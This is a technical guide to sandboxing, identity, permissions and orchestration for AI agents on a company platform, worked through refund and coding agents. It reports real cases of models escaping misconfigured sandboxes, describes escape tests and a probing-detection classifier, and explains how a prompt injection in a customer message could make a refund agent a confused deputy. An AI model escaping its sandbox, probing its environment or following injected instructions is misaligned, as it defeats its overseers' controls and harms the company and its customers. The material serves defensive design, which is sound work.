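An agent that is allowed to reach a destination may be able to send data there as well as read from it. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher reported that files could leave Claude Cowork's sandbox through Anthropic's own API, the interface for calling its models, which the product needs in order to work. The company had thought of its list of allowed destinations as a filter on where requests could go. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available there, so its proxy checks whose session a request belongs to as well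 as where the request is going.

By the same reasoning, any service that a sandbox can reach is part of the sandbox's boundary. A service may store files, forward messages or run programs, and it does so with its own network access rather than the sandbox's. Suppose the coding agent can reach only one internal build server, but that server runs any code it receives and has an open connection to the internet. The agent's code can then reach the internet too. The platform team should check what each reachable service can itself reach and what it will do on request.

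METR limits what each permission allows with a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. For ordinary named hosts, the proxy accepts only read requests with almost no content attached. For example, code can copy a repository from GitHub but can't push changes to it. The proxy also refuses connections to private network addresses, even when a permitted name resolves to one. METR points out that a request's URL can still carry information out, so the proxy reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them all. Programs that ignore proxy settings also break. The proxy logs every request it allows, although METR warns that some log entries may be lost.

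Coding agents most often need outbound access to download packages. A package mirror, which is an internal copy of a public package collection, removes the need for a direct connection. A mirror with a fixed, approved set of packages gives the best protection, but someone has to add new ones, and the agent will fail on any project that needs a missing package. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand is more convenient, but it forwards requests from the sandbox to the outside. Either kind can still contain harmful packages copied from the public collection. Every team uses the mirror, so sandboxes should be able to read from it but never write to it.

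Full internet access suits agents that must work with unknown websites, provided the sandbox holds nothing confidential. Even then, METR blocks the platform's own internal network, so full access doesn't include the company's databases. Full access can also make records less detailed, because on some of METR's configurations it bypasses the proxy and its request log.

Some tools run outside the sandbox, so even a sandbox with no network access doesn't restrict them. Several model providers, for example, offer web search or code execution on their own servers. METR recommends treating such a tool as a grant of network access. Turning on the provider's web search could move the invented search agent into Tier 3, as letting it send email would, because a search query can carry confidential text to an outside server.

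Google's two managed agent services both build on its Antigravity agent but have different network defaults, so teams should check the default for the exact product they use. On the Gemini API, an agent's sandbox has unrestricted outbound access unless the developer restricts it. On Google's business platform, the sandbox has no external network access until the developer lists permitted domains, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. If a developer moves a project from the first service to the second, downloads will stop working. Moving in the other direction is worse because everything keeps working, even though the sandbox now has unrestricted outbound access.

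In August 2026, Anthropic set a far stricter rule for outside organisations that test how well its unreleased models can hack with reduced safeguards. By default, their sandboxes may connect only to the model's API, and the keys must stay outside the sandbox. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic first works with the tester to check whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The rule followed the disclosure in July that Claude had reached real systems from a misconfigured third-party environment.

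Google's open default is meant to let a developer build something in minutes, while Anthropic's rule is meant to contain models that people have asked to attack things. An ordinary company needs something between the two, and closer to Anthropic's rule if its agents run code. It can even go further without giving up much. On METR's platform, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model's API that could be misused.

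Someone also has to control the list of destinations. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* lets each project set the list for its coding agents in one of the project's files. This is convenient, but a coding agent may be able to edit that file, so the protection depends on GitLab's rule that another person approves changes to it. METR's strict level doesn't let a task widen its own access. A shared platform can combine the two by letting the product team choose destinations from a longer list that only the platform team can extend.

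### Checking isolation before each run

A running sandbox may not match its configuration file, even if the file is correct. Suppose the coding agent starts 2,000 sandboxes a week on 50 machines, and one machine missed an update to its network rules. About 40 runs a week will land on that machine. Testing one randomly chosen machine each week would take about a year, on average, to find the problem, whereas a check at the start of every run would find it on the first run there.

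The platform can make these checks automatically before it hands the sandbox to the agent:

1. Read the settings back from the running sandbox, including its type of isolation, the folders it can see and its permitted destinations, and compare them with the approved configuration.
2. From inside the sandbox, try to contact a public website, an internal system such as the payment database, and another run's sandbox. All three attempts should fail.
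3. Contact something that should work, such as the package mirror. If this fails as well, the failures in step 2 may only mean that the network is down.
4. Confirm that the blocked attempts appear in the log.
5. Search the files and settings visible to the agent for passwords and keys.
6. Start the agent only if every check succeeds, and attach the results to the trace.

All of this should take seconds. Tests that exhaust the sandbox's memory, disk and time limits take longer, so they can wait until the configuration changes. AI Engineer recommends judging a sandbox by the evidence for each guarantee, such as a failed connection attempt for "no direct network traffic", rather than by the name of its technology.

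Software can enforce part of the first step. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, has an agent sandbox project whose documentation includes a policy that rejects any sandbox without gVisor. METR checks each sandbox's final settings, because other programs in a cluster may change them after submission, and rejects any setting that nobody has reviewed. It doesn't yet test automatically for escapes before a sensitive run. It advises users to read the permitted destinations themselves and to launch one small run before a large one.

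The test in step 2 should record whether a connection succeeded, not whether something looked dangerous. Some system features that an ordinary container would lock appear to be open inside gVisor, but they are gVisor's imitations and don't affect the host. So a scanner that only checks for open features would rate gVisor as the weaker sandbox.

Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run a more demanding test before they begin. The model to be evaluated first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants this testing to be long because an evaluation may repeat a task thousands of times, which would make even a rare escape likely. If a model escapes once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance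 of seeing an escape is only about 2% in 20 trial attempts, but about 95% in 3,000 real runs.

An ordinary platform team can do that exercise once for each pre-approved configuration rather than for every run, and repeat it whenever the team upgrades the isolation software or starts using a much more capable model.

Anthropic asks evaluators to state in the agent's instructions what is in scope, and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the order still applies but the description is false. Anthropic thinks a false statement of this kind may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it encountered in July were real. Evaluators must also confirm that the task is solvable, and run a monitor that has been given the scope and can end the run.

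Anthropic says the July incidents showed it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its models escaped a sealed sandbox, which prompted Anthropic's investigation and was a reason to strengthen the sandbox as well. Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no escapes from its sandbox tooling, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to an outside compromise. These results suggest that ordinary configuration mistakes deserve at least as much checking as exotic attacks, though the automated monitors used in the search can miss things.

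Besides secrets, a sandbox can reveal who operates the agent. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent identified AISI as its operator from inside the sandbox.

### Resetting the sandbox and keeping teams apart

The safest way to reset a sandbox is to destroy it and create another from a fixed image. Cleaning up a used one requires knowing everything the agent changed, including packages it installed and programs it left running. Before destroying the sandbox, the platform saves the run's intended result, such as a proposed code change. The harness writes the trace outside the sandbox, so the trace survives too.

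Managed services don't always work this way. Google Cloud's sandbox keeps its files and installed packages for seven days, and each new use restarts that period, so an environment that somebody uses every six days never expires. Several agents can also share one environment by giving the same identifier, which is useful when two agents work on one report. But if the refund agent and the search agent used the same identifier by mistake, any employee who asks the search agent a question could get access to customers' payment records. The platform should generate a new identifier for each run and never let teams type one in.

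Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents* describes a better pattern for repeated work. The developer prepares a base environment once, and each run of the saved agent starts with a fresh copy of it. Any problem in the base will be in every run, so the team should build the base from a list of known files rather than save an environment that an agent has already worked in.

Some state has to outlast the sandbox, such as an agent's notes about a project. Anthropic warns that hostile instructions hidden in saved notes return each time the agent starts, so a clean sandbox doesn't remove them. Each agent's notes should be kept separate and belong to one team, and the platform should scan them like any other outside text when it loads them.

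Failed runs can leave sandboxes behind. Inspect has a command for removing them, but according to AISI's *inspect sandbox*, it removes every environment of the chosen type unless the user names a single one. On a machine that several teams share, one team's routine clean-up could therefore end another team's work, so the platform team should run the command itself.

Teams also need protection from each other while runs are in progress. METR's sandboxes share machines, and network rules attached to each run stop it from contacting the others. METR cautions that these rules are the only network separation between runs, even though the sandboxes sit in a common area of the cluster. In an example from Kubernetes, a label with the team's name determines which outside addresses each sandbox may reach, so the refund and coding teams can have different lists of allowed addresses on one cluster. Anyone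 who can change the label can change these permissions, so only the platform should be able to set it. METR avoids this problem in its own checks by ignoring labels and using names that the platform assigns.

For especially sensitive work, using separate machines is simpler than adding more rules. Google Cloud's *Harden workload isolation with GKE Sandbox* requires the cluster's system programs to run on different machines from gVisor sandboxes. A platform team can likewise run Tier 3 agents on separate machines, though this leaves some capacity idle.

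The platform team can test the reset with a harmless marker. One team's run writes a unique word to a file, the package cache and the agent's notes, and then ends. Another team's run then starts on the same machine and searches for the word. If it finds the word, data has passed between the teams, and the store that held it needs fixing. The platform team should also repeat the test with the first run stopped halfway, because clean-up code often works only when a run ends normally.

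### A sandbox for the coding agent

The coding agent runs third-party packages and code that nobody has read, on machines that other teams use. Operating-system permissions are too weak for this, and ordinary containers would make every team on the machine depend on the same kernel. A full virtual machine would protect well, but the agent only edits files and runs tests, so it doesn't need a complete operating system. The remaining options are gVisor and a micro virtual machine.

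Published advice doesn't settle the choice. Northflank, which sells this kind of hosting, recommends micro virtual machines for untrusted code and gVisor for agents that compute heavily but read and write little. A test suite doesn't fit the second description. Either option meets METR's strict level, but METR suggests gVisor for tasks that need a browser's own sandbox, as some of the billing software's tests do.

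The platform team can choose a sandbox by repeating 200 recent test runs under each option. Suppose the median run takes 6 minutes in an ordinary container, 7 in gVisor and 6.5 in a micro virtual machine. The results match the container's in 196 of the gVisor runs but only 182 of the micro virtual machine runs, mostly because the browser tests fail there. gVisor is then the better default, since an extra half-minute per run is a smaller burden than having developers investigate 18 false failures in every 200 runs instead of four. The four runs that failed in gVisor can use the micro virtual machine if they pass there. They shouldn't go back to an ordinary container, which would give the exceptions the weakest protection.

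The team might still choose the micro virtual machine for repositories that accept code from outside the company. An attacker could write such code to exploit a known weakness in gVisor, and the micro virtual machine's lower compatibility is acceptable for a small number of runs.

The sandbox's outbound access can be limited to reading from the package mirror. The platform copies the repository in before the agent starts, and the tool gateway pushes the finished change to a branch, so the sandbox never connects to the code host. The harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. Tests that normally contact a payment provider use a mock inside the sandbox. The model provider's web search stays off.

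When an agent's branch arrives, the company's build server may automatically run the agent's code, often with passwords and open internet access that the sandbox was supposed to deny. The build server should either run the agent's branches under the same isolation or wait to run them until a person has read the change.

Startup order also matters. Anthropic fixed three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project. The platform should therefore treat a repository's settings files as untrusted input, and the harness should act on them only inside the sandbox.

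Once these choices have passed the escape test and the marker test, central reviewers can approve them as a configuration that any team's coding agent may use. If a team later asks for another destination, the reviewers need to check only that destination, what the agent could do there, and what the destination can reach.

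## Giving agents identities and permissions

A sandbox can keep the refund agent away from systems it doesn't need, but the agent has to reach the payment system to do its work. What it can do there depends on the rights attached to the identity it presents.

### Why a shared account isn't enough

The quickest way to connect 40 agents from 12 teams to a company's systems is to create one service account and give every team its key. That account needs every right that any of the agents needs, so the search agent could issue refunds too. If an agent issues a wrong refund, the payment system's log shows only the account's name, not which agent sent it. Anyone who finds the key in a log file gets the access of all 12 teams. Cancelling the key would stop every agent in the company, so some people will probably want to wait until the evening to do it.

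The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in an August 2026 blog post that long-lived keys can sit unencrypted in settings files and logs, and that they may not prove who is using them, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post.

If an agent logs in as the employee who asked for the work, every action is recorded under a person's name, but FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log can't show whether the employee or the agent acted. The agent also gets permissions it doesn't need, because it can do everything the employee can. For example, a refund agent logged in as a clerk could read her payslip and book her leave.

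### From a named user to a short-lived token

A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and lets a named person delegate a small part of her authority to it. For a refund, the steps could be these:

1. The registry holds a permanent identity for the refund agent. When a run starts, the platform issues a separate identity for that run.
2. A clerk signs in and fills in a form asking the agent to deal with order 4471.
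3. The harness asks the company's authorisation server for a token, a piece of data that proves permission. It presents the agent's own credential and proof that the clerk has signed in.
4. The server issues a token that names both the clerk and the agent. The token works only at the tool gateway, only for order 4471 and only for ten minutes.
5. The gateway checks each proposed call. If the call is allowed, the gateway fetches the payment system's credential from a vault and makes the call itself.
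6. The platform cancels the token when the run ends.

Steps 3 and 4 use an existing procedure called token exchange. It extends OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the new token lists the user and the agent in separate fields, so the receiving system can check both. The paper argues that without such an extension, teams either let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a permanent key with broad access, and that both choices destroy accountability.

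Giving each run its own identity helps when a refund agent handles 20 cases at once and one goes wrong. The platform team can stop that run without stopping the others, and can match each payment to a single trace.

A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a token. A 90-day key stolen on its first day is usable for almost 13,000 times as long as a ten-minute token. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An extension called DPoP reduces this risk by tying the token to a secret key that the rightful holder keeps, so a thief can't use a copy of the token without that key.

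If the coding agent works for six hours, it has to renew its token repeatedly, and each renewal is a chance to check that the developer is still employed and still wants the job done. Between renewals, a token can be out of date. If the clerk loses her refund rights a minute after the server issues a ten-minute token, the token still lists those rights for another nine minutes, so the gateway should look up her current rights before any payment.

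*AI Identity* describes vaults that give the caller only a reference to a credential, so code in the sandbox can't copy the credential itself. Hostile code can still use the credential through the gateway, so the gateway has to check every call as strictly as if the agent held the credential.

The refund agent runs its nightly batch at two in the morning, when no clerk is signed in. The platform can store each clerk's delegation with the refund she queued and exchange it for a token when the agent processes that refund. This is better than giving the batch a standing permission from the agent's owner, which would put the owner's name on every refund. If a clerk leaves the company before the batch runs, her refund goes to a colleague.

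### Combining the user's, the agent's and the task's permissions

Companies usually define employees' permissions by role. A role-based rule gives everyone in a role the same permission, such as letting refund clerks refund up to £500. An attribute-based rule depends on facts about the person, the agent, the order or the time, such as letting a clerk refund orders from her own region within 30 days of delivery.

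Roles are easy to list and review, but they multiply as conditions are added. Three regions, four refund limits and two product lines would require 24 clerk roles, while one attribute-based rule could cover them all. But that rule depends on accurate data. If someone records an order under the wrong region, the wrong clerk can refund it. It makes sense to use roles to determine which tools a person or agent may call, and attributes to limit particular calls.

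The effective permission for a run should be the intersection of three sets:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

An agent's action goes ahead only if the user's rights, the agent's own rights and the task's scope all allow it. Without the check on the user's rights, an employee could ask the search agent for a salary file that she can't open herself. Without the check on the agent's rights, a program that can repeat a mistake hundreds of times an hour would have limits meant for a careful person. Without the check on the task's scope, a request about one order would give the agent access to every order.

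*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining the rules by union would let one generous rule override all the strict ones. Its formula instead takes the intersection of what the developer declared, what the operator granted and what the context permits. The formula doesn't list the user's rights, so a company that adopts it would have to make sure they are accounted for.

Suppose the clerk may refund up to £500 on any order. The refund agent may refund up to £100 and needs a person's approval for anything above £50. The task specifies order 4471, for which the customer paid £140.

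| The agent proposes | Clerk's rights | Agent's rights | Task's scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 on order 4471 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The gateway pays |
| £80 on order 4471 | Yes | Yes, with approval | Yes | The gateway waits for a person |
| £140 on order 4471 | Yes | No | Yes | Refused, though the clerk can pay it herself |
| £40 on order 4472 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| A new address for the customer | Yes | No | No | Refused |

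The agent can therefore refund at most £100, and only on one order. But if the gateway checked each call separately, the agent could refund £40 three times, for a total of £120, without any approval. So the gateway must keep a running total of the order's refunds and apply the limits to that total.

If a clerk asks an agent to refund £30, the agent's permission should specify that amount as well as the operation. *Beyond OAuth* gives a similar example, in which a user tells an agent with a $500 limit to pay $100, which doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499. Ordinary OAuth scopes can't express this because they permit an operation, such as a transfer, without fixing the amount or the payee. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can include these details. *Beyond OAuth* criticises this approach because every call then needs its own authorisation, which comes close to asking the user to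 confirm each step. This is a serious drawback for an agent that makes 50 varied calls, but a refund task usually needs only one payment.

Some tasks can't be scoped so exactly. When a developer asks the coding agent to repair a test, nobody knows yet which files the agent will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a general problem, since the initial permissions must let an agent discover what it needs while still limiting what it can do next. The platform could let the coding agent read anywhere in the repository but write only to one branch. Several systems in the paper's survey use a model to work out the necessary permissions from the task description. A platform can safely use the model's suggestions to narrow the permissions its rules allow, but should never use them to widen those permissions.

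Agents may also pass work to other agents. If the refund agent asks a second agent to write the apology letter, the second one needs the customer's name and address but no payment rights. OAuth's token exchange can record that chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain doesn't reduce the authority at each handover. The platform has to reduce it by issuing the second agent a new token with fewer rights. Zou and colleagues sensibly add that the new token must expire no later than the original, and that cancelling the original must cancel everything derived from it.

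An allowed call can also give an agent a resource that nobody authorized it to use. For example, the coding agent might start a test database and receive its administrator password. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) argues that the platform should decide separately whether the agent may use such a resource. In this case, the gateway could keep the password in the vault and allow only the queries the test needs.

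### When content misdirects an agent

A customer's message might contain a prompt injection that asks for refunds on several other orders. If the model follows it, the payment system receives a well-formed request from an agent that is allowed to make refunds and is using its own valid token. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

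The damage depends on how the company has set up permissions. With the shared account, the message could affect any order and trigger a payment of any amount the account allows. If the agent had its own standing permission but no task scope, it could refund up to £50 on one order after another until it reached the limit on the number of refunds. With a token for order 4471, it could pay at most £50 without approval, to the customer who sent the message.

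Permissions still can't prevent a refund to a customer who lies about a damaged parcel, because the clerk asked for a refund on this order. The company needs evidence about the parcel, such as the courier's delivery record.

The task's scope also has to come from a trusted source. In the example, the order number comes from the clerk's form. If the agent took it from the customer's email, whoever wrote the email would determine the scope. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence a decision and a source that may grant authority. The agent can use the email to learn why the customer wants the money back, but not as authorisation for a payment.

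Tool design can remove some of the risk. If the refund tool always pays the customer's original card, it doesn't need to accept an account number, so hostile text can't redirect the money. Where a tool must accept a sensitive value, the gateway can check where the value came from, as ToolFence, a system described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, does. The platform can also have a model without tools read the customer's message and choose a reason from a fixed list, so that the agent with payment rights receives only the reason. This works only while the list stays fixed, because a free-text box for "other reasons" would let the hostile text through.

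Combinations of permissions need their own rules. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but the token can't stop the agent from using both to email a confidential document to an outsider. A gateway that records what the agent does during a run can block email to outsiders once the agent has read something confidential.

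Such a rule quickly blocks harmless work if it treats the whole run as confidential and untrusted after the agent reads a single document. Zou and colleagues propose labelling each piece of stored information separately, so that a harmless user preference stays usable after the agent has read a private email and an unknown web page. They acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs where one source ends and another begins, and that the system might then label it too leniently. The search agent avoids the problem as long as it can't send email.

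In its ten principles for agent identity, from October 2026, NIST treats the confused deputy as a problem that no single control solves. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* lists the controls that must be combined: delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. Least privilege means giving an agent only the rights it needs. A deterministic decision comes from ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request, so persuasive text can't change it.

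### Approving single actions

The gateway holds refunds above £50 until a person approves them. This helps only if the person reads the request, and Claude Code users paid less attention to its prompts as they became more frequent. NIST's August post, as reported by @IT, compares this to people accepting repeated login prompts on their phones without thinking. It warns that such approvals can weaken accountability, since the record shows that a person approved a request she may never have read.

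Suppose the refund agent handles 400 refunds a day and a clerk has to approve the 100 that exceed £50. At 30 seconds each, this takes 50 minutes. If a cautious manager lowers the threshold to £20, perhaps 280 refunds need approval, which takes two hours and 20 minutes. The clerk will probably start to hurry and give the large refunds less attention than before.

Clerks may approve most refunds because most are correct, so a high approval rate doesn't prove they are careless. The platform team can test this by adding a few fake requests that a careful clerk would refuse, such as a refund for an order that never shipped, and making sure the gateway can't pay them. If clerks approve eight out of ten fake requests, the approval step provides little protection, and the team should ask for fewer approvals or show clerks better information.

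The approval screen should show the customer, the order, the amount and earlier refunds, taken straight from the company's records. The agent's summary can appear below them, but hostile text may have influenced it. Each approval should cover exactly one action. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that ties the user's consent to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation, so the agent can't use an approval for £80 to pay £85.

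The approval request should also reach the person through a channel the agent doesn't control. In CIBA, an existing procedure, the company's login service sends the request to a device the user registered earlier. Approvals should expire too, because a colleague may refund the same customer by phone while the request waits. The gateway has to check the order again just before it pays.

When the clerk who started the task approves the refund, she confirms that she wants it, but nobody else has checked it. A second person should approve larger sums and actions that could hurt another team. No approval should raise the agent's limit. If a clerk could approve the £140 refund in the table, the £100 limit would hold only when she was paying attention, so she should make that payment herself.

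NIST's post describes an alternative to constant prompts, a "flight plan" that a person approves before the run. The plan defines what the agent may do, and the platform stops the agent if it deviates. This suits the coding agent, which might otherwise ask about every command, better than it suits refunds, where the decision usually depends on facts that emerge during the run. Approving a new version of an agent before release is a separate step that belongs to central review.

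### A library in the agent's process or a separate gateway

The checks described so far could run in a policy library or in the tool gateway. The library runs in the same process as the agent's harness, which calls it before each tool call. The gateway runs as a separate service.

The library is easier to start with. A team adds it to their code, it responds almost instantly, and it has access to the conversation and the agent's plan. The gateway adds a network trip to each tool call and usually receives only the call. At 20 milliseconds per trip, a run with 40 tool calls would take 0.8 seconds longer, which few users would notice.

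Zou and colleagues argue against relying on a library in the agent's process to check tool calls. Any code in a process can change that process's memory, so a compromised agent could alter the rules, skip the check or call the tool directly. Their main example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the agent's process. They note that the toolkit is documented as providing only application-level governance. They propose AgentKernel, a layer that holds the agent's keys and controls its access to models, tools and stored data. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel would also give the host's operating system a list of permitted files and connections. The list would also apply to any programs the tool starts, which a check on the tool call alone can't control.

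The basic argument is sound and doesn't need an experiment, because it follows from how processes work. The evidence for AgentKernel itself is much weaker. The paper reports no experiments and leaves performance measurements, security testing and formal proofs for later. It compares AgentKernel with six other systems on features taken from AgentKernel's own design, and the researchers assigned the ratings themselves from public documentation and code. Two of the checks use language models, and nobody has yet measured how well those models resist attack when used this way. The paper's claim that strong enforcement lets companies safely give agents wider access is plausible but untested.

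The paper also weakens its own contrast between a library and a separate layer by allowing a company to deploy AgentKernel as an embedded library, provided the agent has no other route to its models, tools and data. The company has to ensure this itself. A gateway has the same weakness, since the refund agent could bypass it with one old payment key left in its settings. An embedded library can work if it only passes requests to a service that holds the keys elsewhere. So where the credentials are kept and which network routes the agent can use matter more than whether the product is called a library or a gateway.

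A platform team can test in an afternoon whether the refund agent's limits are enforced outside its own process. The team removes the policy library from a test copy of the agent and has the copy request a disallowed £140 refund through the gateway. It then tries to reach the payment system directly from the copy's process. If both attempts fail, the gateway and network rules provide the protection, and the agent's limits don't depend on the library. If either succeeds, the company has been relying on the agent's own process to limit the agent.

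It makes sense to keep the checks in both the library and the gateway. The library can warn the model early that a refund is too large, which avoids a wasted call, but the gateway should make the final decision. When the two disagree, the platform team should find out why. The most likely cause is that one team still runs an old version of the library.

The gateway must also ensure that the tool acts on the same object it checked. If it checks order 4471 but passes the tool only a customer's name, the tool may look up a different order. ZTAC, a system described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, avoids such mismatches by identifying the exact object before deciding whether to allow the operation, then confirming at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

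### The state of the standards

Much of this can use existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, lists standards that NIST was considering for a demonstration project. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and call outside tools. The table combines items from that list with the OAuth extensions described above.

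| Standard | What it provides | What the platform still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| MCP authorisation | An OAuth-based way for an agent to gain access to a tool server | Limits on amounts, orders and totals |
| OAuth token exchange | A token that names both the user and the agent | Fewer rights at each handover |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Details such as an amount or payee in the request for a token | The decision on what to allow |
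| SPIFFE | A cryptographic identity for a running program | A link to the user and the task |
| SCIM | A way to create, update and remove identities across systems | Login checks and permissions |
| NGAC | Attribute-based rules for users and objects | Accurate attributes |

MCP mainly uses OAuth for authorisation and follows the draft of version 2.1. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this version protects tokens better but leaves delegation and scopes unchanged. Zhou and Zhang call MCP's scopes coarse-grained. A tool server that follows the MCP specification can therefore verify that the refund agent may use the refund tool, but the company has to enforce the £100 ceiling and the restriction to order 4471 itself.

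SPIFFE is a framework for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it and checks which program is asking for one. The identity replaces the password that a team would otherwise put in the agent's settings. But it belongs to the running program, and Zou and colleagues object that it doesn't show who developed the agent, what code it contains or who operates it. The registry can supply some of this information if the run's identity is linked to an entry listing the agent's version and owner.

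In its concept paper, NIST mostly asked questions, including how to give an agent the fewest rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and it received more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and FedScoop reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre also outlined a demonstration with agents in software development. On 27 October, Booth (2026) published the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. They include a distinct identity for every agent, minimal and revocable access, and records that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't satisfy all ten, and it plans a practice guide with worked implementations.

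Others have found similar gaps. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that people expect finer control than current identity systems provide. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey published in July, lists only two papers under identity and credential delegation.

A platform team can use OAuth and SPIFFE for identities and tokens now, without waiting for NIST's guide, and keep the refund limits and task scopes as separate rules in the gateway. If a later standard offers a better way to express those rules, the team can change the gateway without rewriting 40 agents.

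## Running, limiting and stopping agents

Permissions control whether the refund agent may make a particular call, while orchestration controls how many calls it can make, what happens when one fails, and whether anyone can stop the agent halfway. The most detailed public accounts of orchestration come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell managed agent services. These accounts are good evidence of how the companies designed their services but contain few measurements of how often the services fail.

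### From the queue to the sandbox

When a clerk submits a refund, the platform should save the request in a queue before confirming it. Otherwise a crash could lose a refund that the clerk believes is on its way. An orchestrator then claims the request for a short period and keeps renewing the claim while it works. If it crashes, the claim expires and another orchestrator takes over. A request can therefore sometimes run twice, for instance if the first orchestrator was slow rather than crashed.

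Messages to an agent that is already working need a queue too. The agent server from Docker, a maker of container software, lets a program interrupt the current turn with a message or hold the message until the turn ends. A correction such as "that's the wrong order" needs to interrupt the agent, while an extra request such as "send an apology letter as well" can wait.

The orchestrator should start a sandbox only when a run needs one. Anthropic used to start one for every session. When it stopped, the 95th-percentile wait for the first output fell by over 90%, a much larger drop than at the median.

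Ending a sandbox takes more care. If the orchestrator crashes, the sandbox may keep running unmanaged. Runloop, which rents out sandboxes, recommends capping each one's lifetime and naming it after its session, so that anyone who finds an abandoned sandbox can trace it. The platform can also end a sandbox too early. OpenAI's *Architecture* tells customers who supply their own sandboxes to confirm that no execution is pending before shutting one down.

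### What has to survive a crash

Anthropic moved its harness and session log out of the sandbox after container failures destroyed whole sessions. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same separation. It accepts a harness inside the sandbox as a convenience for prototypes, but advises keeping approvals, audit logs and recovery state outside any one container. Keeping the log where model-written code can't reach it also prevents that code from altering it, and a harness outside the sandbox can shut the sandbox down and still record what happened.

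OpenAI's software distinguishes three sorts of saved state:

- Run state holds the model's messages, the state of its tools and any approvals. It lets a run continue after waiting two hours for a clerk's decision.
- Session state holds what the harness needs to reconnect to an existing sandbox, for example after the harness restarts.
- A snapshot is a copy of the sandbox's files, from which the platform can start a new sandbox if the old one is gone.

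OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes restoring a run in a fresh container from its last checkpoint. A platform team building this itself must keep the files and the log consistent. If the coding agent's log ends at step 31 but the last snapshot dates from step 28, the model will continue as if the files contained three edits that are missing. Each snapshot should therefore record its position in the log. The coding agent can then repeat the three edits, but an agent that had sent a refund in one of those steps must not send it again.

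The log also has to be more complete than the text currently in the model's context. On long tasks the harness summarises or drops older text to make room, and nobody can be sure which details a later step will need. For example, a replacement harness couldn't use the summary "refunded two orders" to identify which two. Anthropic keeps every event in the log so that the harness can reread the original.

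### Retries and unique request keys

Suppose a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the harness retries each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The task then succeeds with probability 0.9999^50, or about 99.5%.

Real failures are often not independent. A call that fails because the connection dropped will probably succeed on a second try, but one that fails because of a missing permission won't. If half of the failures recur on every retry, one retry raises the success rate only to about 78%. The harness should retry connection errors after a short wait and report permission errors to the model or a person. It also can't retry a failure it doesn't detect, such as a search that returns the wrong document without an error.

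Only one layer should retry failed requests. If the harness, the gateway and the payment software each make up to three attempts, one refund can produce 27 requests when the payment system is already having trouble.

Retrying a refund can also pay the customer twice. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, advice for programmers from the payments company Stripe, explains that a program can't tell whether an operation went through if its connection breaks midway. If the refund agent sends 400 refunds a day and loses one reply in 1,000, retrying without checking first would produce about 146 duplicate refunds a year.

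The remedy is to send the same unique key with every attempt at a refund. The platform creates the key and saves it in the log before the first attempt, so a replacement harness can reuse it. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company stores the first result for each key and returns that result whenever the key is sent again, without repeating the operation. It rejects a repeated request if the details have changed, so if a bug changes £40 to £45 on the second attempt, Stripe returns an error instead of making a payment.

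Stripe stores server errors as well as successful results under an idempotency key, so repeating a request with the same key returns the same error. If an agent's refund request fails this way, the platform has to check whether the refund exists and create a new key only if it doesn't. Stripe may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key starts a new refund. A nightly batch that crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday must therefore check the payment records before retrying any refunds.

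The keys also fail if every tool call gets a new one. After a timeout, the model may propose the same refund again as a new tool call, and the customer is then paid twice. The gateway should instead derive the key from the clerk's original request. The order number and amount aren't enough to identify a refund, because a customer may be owed two separate £40 refunds on one order.

### Limits on steps, time, spending and simultaneous runs

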